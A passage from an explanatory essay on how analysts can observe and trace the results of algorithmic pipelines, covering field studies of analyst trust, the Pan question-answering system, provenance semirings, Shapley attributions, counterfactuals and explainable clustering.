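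The setting may have been reasonable, since a warship may prefer false alarms to missed attacks. But with that setting, the label was closer to a worst-case assumption, and the sailor mistook it for an identification.

In another incident, a signals intelligence collector understood a system's weaknesses well enough to work around them. The collector used the system to flag signals that a human might have missed, but did not rely on it to classify them. Trusting the system for some tasks and not others is a better result of understanding it than simply trusting it more.

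The Alan Turing Institute's 2022 report *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta, drew on consultations with people in the field. According to UKAuthority, it found that technical explanations of machine learning tended to focus on mathematics. It recommended giving data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies different explanations, and involving analysts in testing prototypes.

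The institute followed this with a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, and ran an election security exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise used outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

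Officials were generally more confident that AI could identify events than that it could determine their causes. They were also readier to trust its findings when interpretable non-AI sources agreed. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching. Still, preferring to have a second source makes sense when someone can't inspect the first.

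### What was missing

The complaints are easier to compare when sorted by what the analyst couldn't see. Some people didn't know what had gone into the system. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the 30 incidents to see how other people's dealings with an AI system affected its user's trust. He found 27 such effects, seven of which concerned the people who had labelled or selected the data. In one organisation, annotators had to label every item, with no option to answer "I don't know", so their guesses were recorded as facts in the training data. An analyst who saw only the model's output would not be able to tell which answers depended on those guesses.

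This uncertainty can build up in a chain. Hughes and colleagues warn that one model's output may combine sources of varying reliability and then become the input to another model. The chain can also include people. One of Dorton's participants couldn't tell whether a system had missed something or a colleague had disregarded its flag. A log of the software alone would show whether the system raised the flag, but not what the colleague did with it.

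Unknown settings troubled experts as well as beginners. Automated machine learning (AutoML) tools choose much of a model's design for the user, including the algorithm and many of its settings. For *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who had used such tools at work. Two of them saw AutoML as a "double black-box", because both the model and the process that selected it are hard to understand.

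Most of the 19 were software engineers, data scientists or machine learning researchers, so a lack of technical training can't be the whole explanation. They wanted to evaluate both the results and the search that led to them, but most platforms explained only the results. One platform reported only its precision, the share of positive answers that are right, which doesn't show how many true cases the model missed. To reconstruct the search, one user studied how the model's performance changed during training, and another compared a random sample of candidates from the search.

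A third complaint was that people had nothing to compare a result with. Jentner and colleagues say that police analysts found automatic methods scary partly because they couldn't examine alternatives. Yet the grid of maps, which gave them plenty of alternatives, made matters worse. They apparently needed a way to change one choice and see its effect.

A software engineer in finance found a simpler comparison. Her company ran its AutoML tool and an older, well-tested model on the same credit scores, and treated a large difference between their outputs as a sign of possible problems. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't establish which model is wrong, so a new model that corrected an old mistake would look suspicious too.

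Other analysts could see the result but couldn't relate it to anything in their field. Montambault, Brumar and colleagues (2022) interviewed six analysts for *PIXAL*, five at a car insurance company and one in health care, who all used software to detect anomalies (unusual records). None felt comfortable reporting a detector's output without inspecting it first. They pointed out that a record the algorithm flags as unusual can be ordinary to someone who knows the business.

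Montambault and colleagues illustrate the problem with sales data from an office supplies shop. A detector that looks for unusual quantities, prices and costs gives high scores to copiers, machines and tables. The scores are correct, but these products simply cost more to make and therefore sell for more, so the analyst has nothing worth telling the executives.

Even when a pattern was worth reporting, all six analysts found it difficult to translate for managers, who wanted an explanation connected to the business and couldn't do much with probabilities or a list of odd records. An AutoML user had the same trouble with clients, who became more confused when he told them why a feature had a value of 0.7.

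PIXAL, the tool that came out of the interviews, groups unusual records by what they have in common, such as a state and a range of dates. It then suggests reasons by finding other columns that correlate with the anomaly scores. In the shop example, this leads the analyst to suspect that winter storms reduced sales in three north-eastern states. Three analysts saw a demonstration, and all expected the tool to help them. However, one had also taken part in the original interviews, and none used the tool for their own work during the study.

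The storm may explain the sales, but it doesn't explain why the detector gave those records high scores. PIXAL works with anomaly scores from any algorithm and doesn't require information about how the algorithm produced them. If a data entry error had caused the high scores, the analyst could still find a correlation with the weather and write a convincing report. Linking a result to familiar concepts makes it easier to use and to question, but it doesn't by itself make the pipeline observable.

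### Which complaints are about observability?

One way to tell whether a complaint is about observability is to ask whether it would disappear if the analyst could see every relevant part of the run and had time to understand it. The complaints from AutoML users who wanted to know how the tool had found a model mostly pass this test, as does the complaint from the person who couldn't tell whether a machine or a colleague had dropped a flag.

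If annotators had to guess when labelling the training data, a note saying so would warn the analyst but would not make the model more accurate. Dorton himself allows that such cases may really be about performance. MITRE (2024) retells another incident from the research with Dorton and Harper, in which users gave up on a predictive system that worked well in the laboratory but would never have enough data to make a prediction in real operations. Its managers cancelled the programme. Those users understood the system's problem. Security officers who get too many false alarms, as in Axelsson's example, would have a similar complaint about accuracy.

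Training is harder to separate from observability, since what an analyst can observe depends partly on training. One test is whether a well-trained colleague could have answered the question from the same screen. On the aircraft carrier, a colleague who knew about the setting would have read the label as a worst case, so a short briefing or a few words beside the label would have helped. Changing the display seems safer, since a briefing helps only the people who attend and remember it.

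Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues for teaching analysts more about AI. Hughes and colleagues also recommend training both officials and analysts. Training would probably help people who misread scores or don't know what a method can do. It would help much less with a commercial AutoML platform that keeps its search secret, because even a machine learning engineer can't study information that the vendor withholds.

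Analysts' training in the subject also matters. In two of Dorton's incidents, participants lost trust in a system because their colleagues had come to depend on it, had stopped learning or practising the work it did, and could no longer recognise its errors. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in plant operators. A clearer display would be of limited use to an analyst who has forgotten how to recognise a correct answer.

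Hughes and colleagues also note that corroborating AI outputs by hand can use up the time the AI saved. In one incident, analysts needed a month or longer to reach their own answer, a range. By then, other people had already accepted the AI's figure, and the analysts effectively had to persuade them to tell their bosses that they had been wrong. Showing the calculation might have exposed the error sooner, but the analysts were also competing with a quick answer that people found more satisfying.

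Giving analysts more control can add to their burden. An earlier version of PIXAL let analysts steer the search for patterns while it ran, for example by suggesting which features to include, but they often didn't know how. Someone looking for anomalies in business costs couldn't be sure whether to include rainfall, and having to decide on the spot led some people to make rushed, wrong choices. Others steered towards the cause they already suspected. The designers removed the steering and let analysts edit the finished patterns instead, which gave them time to look before choosing.

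Analysts' accounts of their own needs are also an imperfect guide to what would improve their decisions. In an experiment described by the National Intelligence University (2023), participants said they relied more on an AI's advice when it came with more explanation, but their choices showed they didn't. Interviews are better evidence of which questions analysts can't answer than of which display would help them answer correctly.

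Nearly all of these people were describing classifiers, detectors and clustering tools, and field studies of analysts who work with language models still seem to be scarce. The AutoML interviews are probably the closest comparison, since an AI agent that builds a pipeline also chooses the steps and settings, and its user may see only the result. Hughes and colleagues say that a language model has to cite its sources accurately so that intelligence analysts can verify its output. Accurate citations would address some of the complaints about unknown inputs, but they wouldn't show which other sources the model had found and left out, or what different steps would have produced.

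## Displays that show analysts what the algorithm did

A few words beside the label would have helped the sailor on the aircraft carrier, but a designer has to know which words to add. A pipeline could report thousands of numbers, and most of them would distract the analyst. Engineers who design control rooms choose what to show using a method called the abstraction hierarchy.

### From purposes down to particulars

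The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed the abstraction hierarchy in the 1970s and 1980s, partly by studying how technicians look for faults. It describes a system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical form. He and Kim Vicente later based ecological interface design on it. Its displays show the system at several of these levels, along with the constraints that govern it, so that people can reason about faults nobody foresaw.

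Here is how the levels might look for a hot-water tank and for a program that clusters burglaries:

| Level | Hot-water tank | Clustering program |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply enough hot water safely | Find burglaries that the same person may have committed |
| Governing principles | Water that flows in must flow out or stay in the tank | Burglaries in a group should resemble each other more than they resemble the rest |
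| General functions | Store, heat and deliver water | Measure resemblance and form groups |
| Components | A tank, a heater and two valves | Twelve equally weighted features, and k-means with five groups |
| Physical form | The size, position and condition of each part | The 2,000 reports, starting centres and software version in one run |

The bottom row for the clustering program lists what went into a particular run, because software has no physical form worth showing to an analyst.

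The row above an entry gives the reason for it, and the row below shows how the system achieves it. For example, the program uses k-means to form groups, and it forms groups to put similar burglaries together. The lower rows show that it measures resemblance with twelve features taken from the 2,000 reports.

By following these links, an analyst can find problems that no single row shows. For example, k-means puts every burglary in a group, but a burglary isn't part of a series if the burglar committed only one. An analyst who compares the algorithm with the purpose can see that some groups probably contain burglaries that don't belong.

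Paudyal and Wong (2018), in *Algorithmic opacity*, applied the hierarchy to algorithms in criminal intelligence, as part of the project that also produced the Concept Explorer. They were worried about the ethics of decisions that rest on computations nobody can inspect, so they looked for the relationships in the system that bear on ethical goals, and for its invariants, the relationships that always hold. They also used an abstraction decomposition space, a grid in which each cell describes one part of the system at one level of the hierarchy. For example, a police force that wants to avoid singling out a neighbourhood could trace that goal down to the feature that records where each crime took place.

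The abstract concludes that such relationships "can be valuable" for making algorithms transparent, but it reports no test with analysts, so this is a design proposal. There is also reason to expect the method to help less here than in a power station. Suppose 10 litres a minute flow into a tank in the power station and 7 flow out. The contents should grow by 3 litres a minute, so if they grow by only 2, the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. The operator can discover this from the display even if no designer anticipated the leak.

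K-means has invariants too. When it stops, every record is in the group with the nearest centre. Unlike the tank's invariants, which come from physics, this one comes only from the code, so it holds even for random data with no groups in it. Checking it could reveal a programming mistake but not a meaningless group. A hierarchy can explain what a clustering program is for and how it works, but the analyst still needs outside evidence that the groups are real.

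### Pan and the missing links

Pan is a question-answering system for criminal investigations. An analyst asks a question in ordinary English, and Pan searches a database of people, phones, vehicles and organisations. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues designed Pan's explanations around how analysts recognise situations (*What are you thinking?*, 2020).

They first interviewed four analysts, each with at least five years' experience, about a memorable investigation. They then extracted the questions the analysts had needed to answer and fitted them to the recognition-primed decision model. The psychologist Gary Klein developed this model from a study of fireground commanders, who make good decisions too quickly to compare many options. According to the model, an experienced person recognises a situation as a familiar kind, and so knows which cues matter, which goals are plausible, what to expect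 and what to do.

For the question "Has [victim name] been reported in any activity?", the parts are roughly these:

- The cues are the victim's name and the word "activity".
- The goal is to confirm whether any such report exists.
- The expectation is that the database contains the name and this kind of link.
- The action is to search for records directly linked to the name.

Each part corresponds to a separate module of code. Pan matches a question to an intention, which is a combination of modules, and runs those modules. The analyst can then open a description of each module's purpose and the constraints it ran under.

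Four other analysts, each with more than ten years' experience, told Hepenstal and colleagues that they wanted to be able to clarify and verify such a system's processes. One was concerned that information might be missing because of the search criteria, and this concern proved justified.

In *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023) tested whether the descriptions help. They recruited ten working analysts from the UK's police, National Crime Agency, military and prison service. All ten saw Pan's answers as a graph of linked people, phones and companies, but only five could also read the process descriptions. The task, based on a real investigation, was to suggest who owned a phone linked to a known criminal's phone by the text "I'll buy the gun." One man was the most likely owner, but the evidence wasn't enough to confirm it.

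When an analyst asked about "connections", Pan looked for the shortest path between two things, up to three links long. If Ann phoned Bob and Bob works for a garage, Ann is two links from the garage. Pan would show that path but leave out a longer route through Ann's sister, and it would show nothing if the shortest path had four links. Analysts can't see this from the graph, because a missing line looks the same whether there is no connection or Pan didn't search far enough.

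One analyst assumed that items with no path between them were not connected, then read the description of what the algorithm did and said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right." Another learned that asking about "associated" items would return only direct links, so asked about "connections" to widen the search. The descriptions therefore improved directability as well as observability. All five analysts who worked without the descriptions misunderstood the system at some point. One of them thought the path on the screen was the only connection and dismissed a woman as a red herring.

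Hepenstal and colleagues classified what the analysts said as showing understanding or misunderstanding, either of the system or of the scenario. They also counted delays of more than three minutes between questions. They compared the two groups' average rates per ten minutes, using one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the descriptions had no effect. The last column doubles it, to allow for an effect in either direction:

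| Prediction for analysts with descriptions | Reported p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| More understanding of the system | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| Less misunderstanding of the system | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Fewer long delays | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| More understanding of the scenario | 0.485 | 0.970 |
| Less misunderstanding of the scenario | 0.364 | 0.728 |

The descriptions helped people understand how Pan had produced the graph. They made no detectable difference to how well people understood the scenario, which makes sense because everyone could read the graph. But with only five people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

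The three significant results are also less secure than they look. Testing five predictions gives five chances of a false positive, and the paper mentions no correction for this. The simplest correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by five, which gives 0.01. The results for misunderstanding and delays still pass, but the one for understanding of the system doesn't. The tests were also one-tailed, which is reasonable only when one direction matters. Earlier researchers had warned that more transparency might overload people, so harm was a real possibility. With two-tailed tests and the correction, the result for delays fails too, and the one for misunderstanding is right at the cut-off.

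The measure of understanding may favour the group with descriptions. For example, Hepenstal and colleagues counted one analyst's remark that a man had "a shortest path connection" to a company as understanding of the system, but people who have just read about shortest paths are more likely to use the phrase. Delays are a more objective measure, but they were rare. About 130 questions, over 90% of the total, came within three minutes of the previous one, so there can't have been more than 14 long delays among all ten analysts. Because of Covid restrictions, the same researcher also operated Pan in every session, and so knew who had the descriptions.

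Still, it is quite believable that telling people about a three-link limit helps them remember it. The analysts' remarks are better evidence for this than the p-values, because they show how the mistakes happened and how the descriptions corrected them. The experiment can't show that the descriptions led to better conclusions, since all ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis and nobody could confirm which was right.

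The Pan experiment does not show that the recognition-primed model is the best way to arrange the descriptions, because it only compared having descriptions with having none. A plain sentence under the graph, such as "Shows one shortest path, up to three links", might have worked just as well. In Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues' *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviews with six defence analysts also fitted the model, which suggests that analysts will find its categories familiar.

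### Watching the computation run

Pan's descriptions explain a search that has already finished. Progressive visual analytics lets people see partial results while a computation is running, and often lets them stop or steer it. This is useful when a full run takes hours, because an analyst who notices that the program is using the wrong records doesn't have to wait for it to finish.

Some progressive systems process a growing sample of the data. Suppose a program estimates what share of burglars came in through a rear window. After 100 randomly chosen reports, it might show 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. After 10,000 reports, the margin would be about one point. The analyst can decide when the answer is precise enough, provided the program reads the reports in random order. If it reads them by date, the first 10,000 might all come from one winter, and the margin would be misleading.

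Other systems show each round of an iterative algorithm. With k-means, an analyst could watch the centres move and the records change groups. This makes the procedure much easier to understand, but the algorithm can finish smoothly with a poor result. For the four records at the corners of a rectangle, an animation of the worse run would show the centres settling almost at once. To see the better grouping, the analyst would need a second run from a different start, shown beside the first.

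A partial result, such as a half-finished clustering, is an early version of what the analyst will eventually see. It differs from an intermediate result, such as the slope that the pump program passed from its first step to its second, which never appears in the final output. A progressive display of the flags alone would leave that slope hidden. For a chain of operations, showing what each step passed on is usually more important than showing results early.

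*Transparency in Interactive Feature-based Machine Learning* (Stoffel, 2018) sketches a display for software that processes text. It shows the software's components in order, joined by lines that are thicker where more documents were modified. A second panel sorts the documents by how heavily the software changed them. An analyst might not care about every component, but would want to know if the software had heavily altered half of the reports before clustering them.

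The sketch was based on a working record of each component's settings and the differences between its input and output. The record was hard to maintain in near-real-world use because it needed so much computing time and memory. Stoffel also considered the full display too detailed for most domain experts, and suggested that a single percentage might be enough for someone deciding whether to use a system.

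### Changing something to see what happens

In most of his thesis, Stoffel instead treats the algorithm as a black box and tries to make its behaviour observable through its inputs and outputs. This suits analysts, who tend to know their data far better than they know the mathematics.

A tool called Minerva uses several linked views to show the features of documents and the classes that a program assigned to the documents based on those features. One view ranks the features by importance, another shows which features tend to have unusual values when the program makes a mistake, and a third shows the spread of a feature's values. Selecting a feature in one view also selects it in the others, and the analyst can open a document with its features highlighted. For example, in a negative tweet that the program wrongly scored as neutral, Minerva highlights the positive and negative words and any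 words that reverse their meaning.

Links between views help analysts check the display itself. Minerva's chart of likely causes of error relies on two simplifying assumptions about how a feature's values are distributed, and the view of the actual values lets the analyst check whether those assumptions hold. Without that view, the chart would be another result the analyst couldn't explain.

Stoffel also worked with the state criminal police of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany on software that predicts where crimes will happen. The software needs a map of areas for which to calculate the risk, and the analysts created these areas by clustering buildings:

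1. The analyst chooses features, such as the number of households, gives each a weight from 1 to 100, and sets the desired size and density of the areas.
2. K-means divides the buildings by location alone, so that every building belongs to an area.
3. A second clustering method uses the chosen features to refine the dense areas.
4. The tool cuts the areas along rivers and large roads, and the analyst can move the borders by hand.
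5. The tool saves the result in a list. The analyst can switch between saved results with one click while the map stays in the same place.

If the clustering splits a uniform housing estate into three areas, the analyst can ask for fewer areas, run it again, and flip between the two maps. Because both maps appear in the same position, a changed border is easy to spot. The same kind of comparison helped users of the Concept Explorer, and it seems to come naturally. In Stoffel's interviews, three groups of law enforcement analysts said that when a result was obviously wrong, they reran the task, first with the same settings and then with different ones. If that didn't help, they went back to working by hand in Excel.

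This habit starts only when a result looks wrong. An analyst who gets a plausible map has no particular reason to vary anything, even though the map can depend just as heavily on an arbitrary setting. A tool could run a few alternative settings automatically and mark the borders that move.

Analysts also have far too many combinations of attributes to test. The police data had nearly 700 attributes, and clustering a city with about 35,500 buildings took two to six minutes. An analyst running the algorithm continuously for eight hours could produce 80 to 240 maps, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Some methods calculate how much each feature contributed, which can at least suggest where to start. Changing one feature at a time can also mislead, as it did with the pump's missing flag.

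Moving borders by hand lets analysts use local knowledge that the data don't contain. But the final area then no longer follows from the features and settings, so anyone who later has to explain why a street was inside it needs to know about the edit.

The police analysts considered the new areas more uniform than the residential quarters in the original data. However, Stoffel didn't test whether people who could compare maps understood the clustering better than people who couldn't. He gave six users a questionnaire about polimaps, a companion tool for viewing the predictions. They mostly rated its usability and features favorably, but those ratings don't show whether they could explain a prediction.

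### When the pipeline changes

These displays took a lot of work to design, and critics can reasonably object that each one fits a single pipeline and becomes outdated when the pipeline changes. An outdated display can be worse than none. If a programmer raised Pan's limit from three links to four and forgot to update the description, an analyst who trusted it would search again for connections Pan had already ruled out. If the programmer lowered the limit to two, the analyst would wrongly rule out connections Pan had never searched for.

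*Promoting Ethical Awareness in Communication Analysis* (Fischer, Hirsbrunner and colleagues, 2022) recommends interactive displays with what-if exploration for intelligence work. Vendors change their software, however, often without explaining how, and the paper notes that it is unclear whether the machine learning models in such tools give reproducible results after an update.

Having the program fill in the description from the settings it used is a partial solution. If the number in "up to three links" comes from the same variable that controls the search, the description can't easily differ from what the search did. Pan's modular design also helps, since replacing one module should require only one new description, but it doesn't help with effects that arise between modules, such as a clustering step that behaves differently because an earlier step discarded some records.

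Stoffel avoids depending on the algorithm by displaying its inputs and outputs. Such a display still works when a vendor replaces one classifier with another, and comparing saved results from before and after the change would show its effect. However, the display can't show what happened between input and output. The approach also isn't fully independent of the algorithm, because his clustering tool has controls for settings that a different method might not use.

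If the police replaced k-means with DBSCAN, which can leave some burglaries outside every group, only the lower rows of the abstraction hierarchy should need new entries. The purpose and general functions would stay the same, so a designer could keep the overall layout and update the details. Someone would still have to notice that the change had removed one problem, the forced grouping of one-off burglaries, and perhaps introduced others.

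Whoever maintains the display can also test it after each update, using cases with known answers. For Pan, one test could be asking for the connection between two people exactly four links apart. If a path appears, the description of the three-link limit is wrong.

This kind of upkeep is practical for a system that hundreds of people use for years, but much less so when an AI agent assembles a new pipeline for each question. Nobody will design and test a display for an analysis that runs once. A chat window also gives users little indication of what the agent can and can't do. The agent could describe each step itself, but somebody would have to check that the description matched the code that ran. Building agents' pipelines from a fixed set of modules that already have tested descriptions, as Pan does, would be more dependable, though it would limit what the agents could do.

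Showing analysts more of what the algorithm did can also conflict with protecting privacy. Fischer and colleagues point out that most of the information in seized communications concerns people who have nothing to do with the crime. A display that shows every message in a group to explain the grouping would expose those people's private lives to the analyst. Hiding the messages protects their privacy but makes it harder for the analyst to discover that the software grouped the messages for a bad reason.

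## Methods that trace an output back to its causes

An analyst who spots a strange result on a good display still has to find its cause. The analyst can trace one flag from a short program by hand. For longer pipelines, researchers have developed methods that calculate an answer. These methods differ in what they treat as a cause (a record, an input, a setting or a step) and in the kind of access they need to the pipeline.

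### Which records a result came from

A result's provenance is the record of the data, steps and settings that produced it. Database researchers have an especially precise theory of provenance because a database query consists of a few well-defined operations.

Suppose a police database contains three records. In record a, a witness reports a van at a burglary. Record b is a parking ticket that names Cole as the van's driver, and record c is an insurance policy that also names him. An officer searches for people connected to the burglary, and the database returns Cole. This result has three kinds of provenance:

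- Where-provenance is the place from which the database copied a value, such as the "driver" field of the parking ticket.
- Why-provenance is the set of records that contributed to the result, which is {a, b, c}.
- How-provenance also shows how the records combined, which is a·b + a·c. A product means that the query used the records together, and a sum means that either term was enough.

Deleting a record amounts to setting its letter to zero. If b is zero, a·c remains, so Cole is still connected to the burglary. If a is zero, nothing remains and the connection disappears. The analyst can see from this that the connection depends entirely on the witness, which isn't apparent from the why-provenance.

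Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) developed this notation in *Provenance Semirings*. In one of their examples, two results have the same why-provenance, records r and s, but their how-provenance is 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If s is unreliable, the first result survives because the query can derive it from r alone, but the second does not.

A semiring is a system with addition and multiplication that follow most of the usual rules. It need not have subtraction or division. Because how-provenance uses only addition and multiplication, people can reuse one expression for several purposes by giving the letters different values. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) describes a version for security clearances, in which a product takes the stricter of two levels and a sum takes the more lenient. If a is confidential, b is top secret and c is secret, then a·b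 is top secret and a·c is secret. Their sum is secret, so an officer with clearance for secret records may see Cole's name.

Totals and averages are harder to handle. Amsterdamer and colleagues give the example of a department with salaries of 20, 10 and 15. Deleting an employee changes the total of 45 but doesn't remove it. Listing the total for every possible set of deletions would take up to 2ⁿ entries for n employees, or more than a billion for 30. Amsterdamer and colleagues attach a letter to each salary in the total, which becomes p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15. Setting p₃ to zero deletes the third employee and gives 30. This expression is much shorter than the list, but it still has a term for every employee.

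Fitting has the same difficulty. Both numbers in the heating formula come from sums over all past bills, so the provenance of a £100 prediction includes every bill. That is accurate, but the household learns very little from it.

Clustering is worse because it also involves comparisons. Amsterdamer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether one such total equals another until the letters have values, so the comparison has to stay in the expression unresolved. No analyst could read the full expression for k-means, which compares 200 million distances when it runs for 20 rounds on a million records and ten groups. Each distance is to a centre that is itself an average over many records.

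A practical alternative is to delete one record at a time and rerun the pipeline. For the pump's flag, this shows that of the five archived faults, only the one with a slope of 2.4 is essential. But a million records would need a million runs, and the test misses records that can replace each other. Deleting only the parking ticket or only the insurance policy changes nothing, although the connection to Cole needs at least one of them.

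For many pipelines, the realistic goal is a simpler record of which data, code and settings went into each run. Even this takes work, and lecture slides from the University of Washington (2013) call provenance outside a database system "much more messy". Analysts need this record to repeat a run reliably, but it doesn't show which data affected the output.

### Dividing an output between its inputs

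When every input contributes, an analyst may want to know how much each one did. Attribution methods calculate a share of the output for each input, and many of them use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among people who worked together. The rule adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when each one arrives:

φᵢ = (1/m!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

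Here m is the number of inputs, and the sum covers all m! orders. S is the set of inputs that came before input i in a given order, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values.

Suppose a lender's program gives a risk score of 70 to an applicant with a late payment and a high card balance. The baseline is an applicant with neither, who scores 10. An applicant with only a late payment scores 30, and one with only a high balance scores 20. If the late payment is counted first, it adds 20 points and the balance adds 40. If the balance is counted first, it adds 10 and the late payment adds 50. Each factor's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, which is (20 + 50)/2 = 35 for the late payment and (40 + 10)/2 = 25 for the balance. The two values sum to 60, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

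Either of two changes was enough to remove the pump's flag, so undoing only one didn't restore it. The Shapley value also handles this case, by assigning half the blame to each change. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't mean that either change had only half the effect it seemed to have.

The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly, since m inputs have 2ᵐ combinations, or about four million for 22 inputs. Some combinations may also be impossible. For example, combining an applicant's age of 20 with a baseline credit history of 30 years describes a person who can't exist, but the model's output for that person still affects the answer.

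The Shapley value is provably the only rule with certain desirable properties, but analysts can still get different explanations from it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the attributions depend on how researchers apply the rule to a model. For instance, some retrain the model on every subset of inputs, while others keep the same model and substitute values for the missing inputs.

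The explanation depends heavily on the baseline. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who already has a high balance, the starting score is 20, so the late payment gets all 50 points of the difference and the balance gets none. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found the same effect in a model that predicts the risk of death. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex stood out. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are correct, so an analyst should state which comparison was used.

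Chen and colleagues show that using an average of the data as the baseline can give the wrong answer for non-linear models. They recommend calculating the attributions against many real examples and averaging the results.

### Passing attributions back through a chain

An explanation of a pipeline's last model may just point to the output of an earlier model. Chen and colleagues pass the attributions backwards from the last model to the earlier ones. Suppose a bank's risk score is 30 points above the baseline, with 24 of these points attributed to a credit company's score and 6 to the applicant's income. The credit company's score is 40 points above its own baseline, so each of those 40 points contributes 24/40, or 0.6, of a point to the bank's score. If 30 of the 40 points come from a late payment and 10 from a new loan, these contribute 18 and 6 points to the bank's score. With the 6 points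 for income, the total is still 30.

Neither company has to show the other its model, although they must cooperate and use the same baselines. Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chain in which a fraud model and a credit model fed their scores into a bank's model. Explaining only the bank's model showed that the fraud and credit scores were important. Passing the attributions back through those two models showed which facts were behind the scores, such as how long ago the applicant had last fallen behind on payments. The method was also far faster than methods that treat the whole chain as a black box.

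The method is an approximation, and it can hide effects that cancel out. Suppose the late payment raises the credit score by 30 and a long credit history lowers it by 30. The credit score then equals its baseline, so calculating its value per point would mean dividing by zero. The rule sets the result to zero, so neither the late payment nor the credit history gets a share, although either alone would have changed the bank's score. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method for debugging and finding leads, and say that exact methods or interpretable models may be better for high-stakes decisions.

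The method is designed for chains of linear models, decision trees and neural networks. A clustering step would need its own attribution rule. The method also treats each fitted model as fixed, so it can't show that an unrelated record in the archive moved a cluster centre. To show that, someone would have to treat the archive as an input and repeat the clustering for each combination of inputs.

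Attributions also depend on which output the analyst explains. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from health surveys, then changed people's weights from kilograms to pounds in some of the test data. The mistake was hard to see in attributions for the model's predictions. It was visible in attributions for the model's error, but only for people who had died. Among survivors, the inflated weights made the model more confident in the right answer.

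Thresholding creates an even sharper difference. Here are the lender's attributions for the score and for flags at two cut-offs, with 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag:

| Output to explain | Neither | Late payment only | High balance only | Both | Late payment's share | High balance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 35 | 25 |
| Flag with a cut-off of 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
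| Flag with a cut-off of 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 25, the high balance accounts for 25 of the score's 60 extra points but contributes nothing to the flag. A lender who explains the flag using the score's attributions would tell this applicant to reduce a balance that made no difference to the decision.

### The smallest change that flips the result

A counterfactual explanation avoids this mistake because it concerns the decision itself. It is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For a pipeline f and actual input x, this means finding the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x).

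The energy company in the earlier example predicted a bill of £100 and flagged any bill more than £30 above the prediction. It would not have flagged the household's £150 bill if the bill had been £20 lower, or if the month had averaged about 4.7°C instead of 8°C, which would have raised the prediction to £120. Whether £20 is a smaller change than 3.3°C depends on how someone chooses to compare pounds with degrees, much as a similarity score depends on the units of its features.

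The household can use both answers to check the flag, by asking whether the meter reading could be off by £20 or whether the weather station is in a warmer place. If a change smaller than the likely measurement error would flip the result, as it would for the pump, the analyst shouldn't rely on the result without further evidence.

Simple algebra is enough for the heating formula. A pipeline with a clustering step is harder to search because its output can jump when an input changes slightly, and each attempt may need a complete run. Twelve features with ten possible values each have a trillion combinations. A program that tries only some of them may find a small change that flips the result without showing that no smaller change would.

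Analysts can also easily read too much into a counterfactual. A pump might lose its flag if its last reading were slightly higher, but the algorithm also flags some pumps with much higher readings. In a face search, the smallest change that would alter the result might be a slight shift in 40 of the numbers in a template, which an analyst could not describe to a court.

People can test the effect of settings in a similar way, by running the pipeline repeatedly with different ones, which is called a sweep. The pump is still flagged with any number of groups from two to five, but not if the cut-off rises from 0.70 to 0.72. An engineer defending the flag would therefore need a good reason for the cut-off but could worry less about the number of groups.

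Settings can depend on each other, so a thorough sweep has to vary them together. Stoffel's clustering tool needed two to six minutes per run. At that speed, testing every combination of ten steps with three options each would take 82 to 246 days. A random sample of 200 combinations would take 7 to 20 hours and estimate how often the result holds to within about seven percentage points.

That share is not the probability that the result is true. A result that holds in 90% of runs may still be wrong because of a data error that all the runs share. The share also depends on which options the analyst included, and adding several nearly identical methods that favour the result would raise it. A sweep is more informative when the analyst chooses the options before seeing any results and reports which settings reverse the conclusion.

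### A small tree in place of clusters

An analyst can require clusters that are easy to explain, instead of trying to explain them afterwards. This is attractive because, as *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) points out, people find it hard even to work out which k-means cluster a record belongs to. The answer usually depends on all the features at once.

*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) replaces the clusters with a small decision tree. Each branching point compares one feature with a cut-off, and each of the k leaves is one cluster. With five clusters, placing a record takes at most four comparisons. A burglary might be in its group because it happened after 10 p.m. and less than a kilometre from a motorway.

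The groups usually have to change to fit such a tree. Researchers measure the resulting loss of quality by the price of explainability, which is the tree's clustering cost divided by the lowest possible cost without a tree. In k-means, the cost is the sum of squared distances from the points to their centres. The related k-medians method sums the distances without squaring them, often measuring each distance by adding up the absolute differences in each feature.

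For example, here are two groups of four records with two features:

- The lower group has two records at (0, 0), one at (2, 0) and one at (0, 2).
- The upper group has two records at (3, 3), one at (1, 3) and one at (3, 1).

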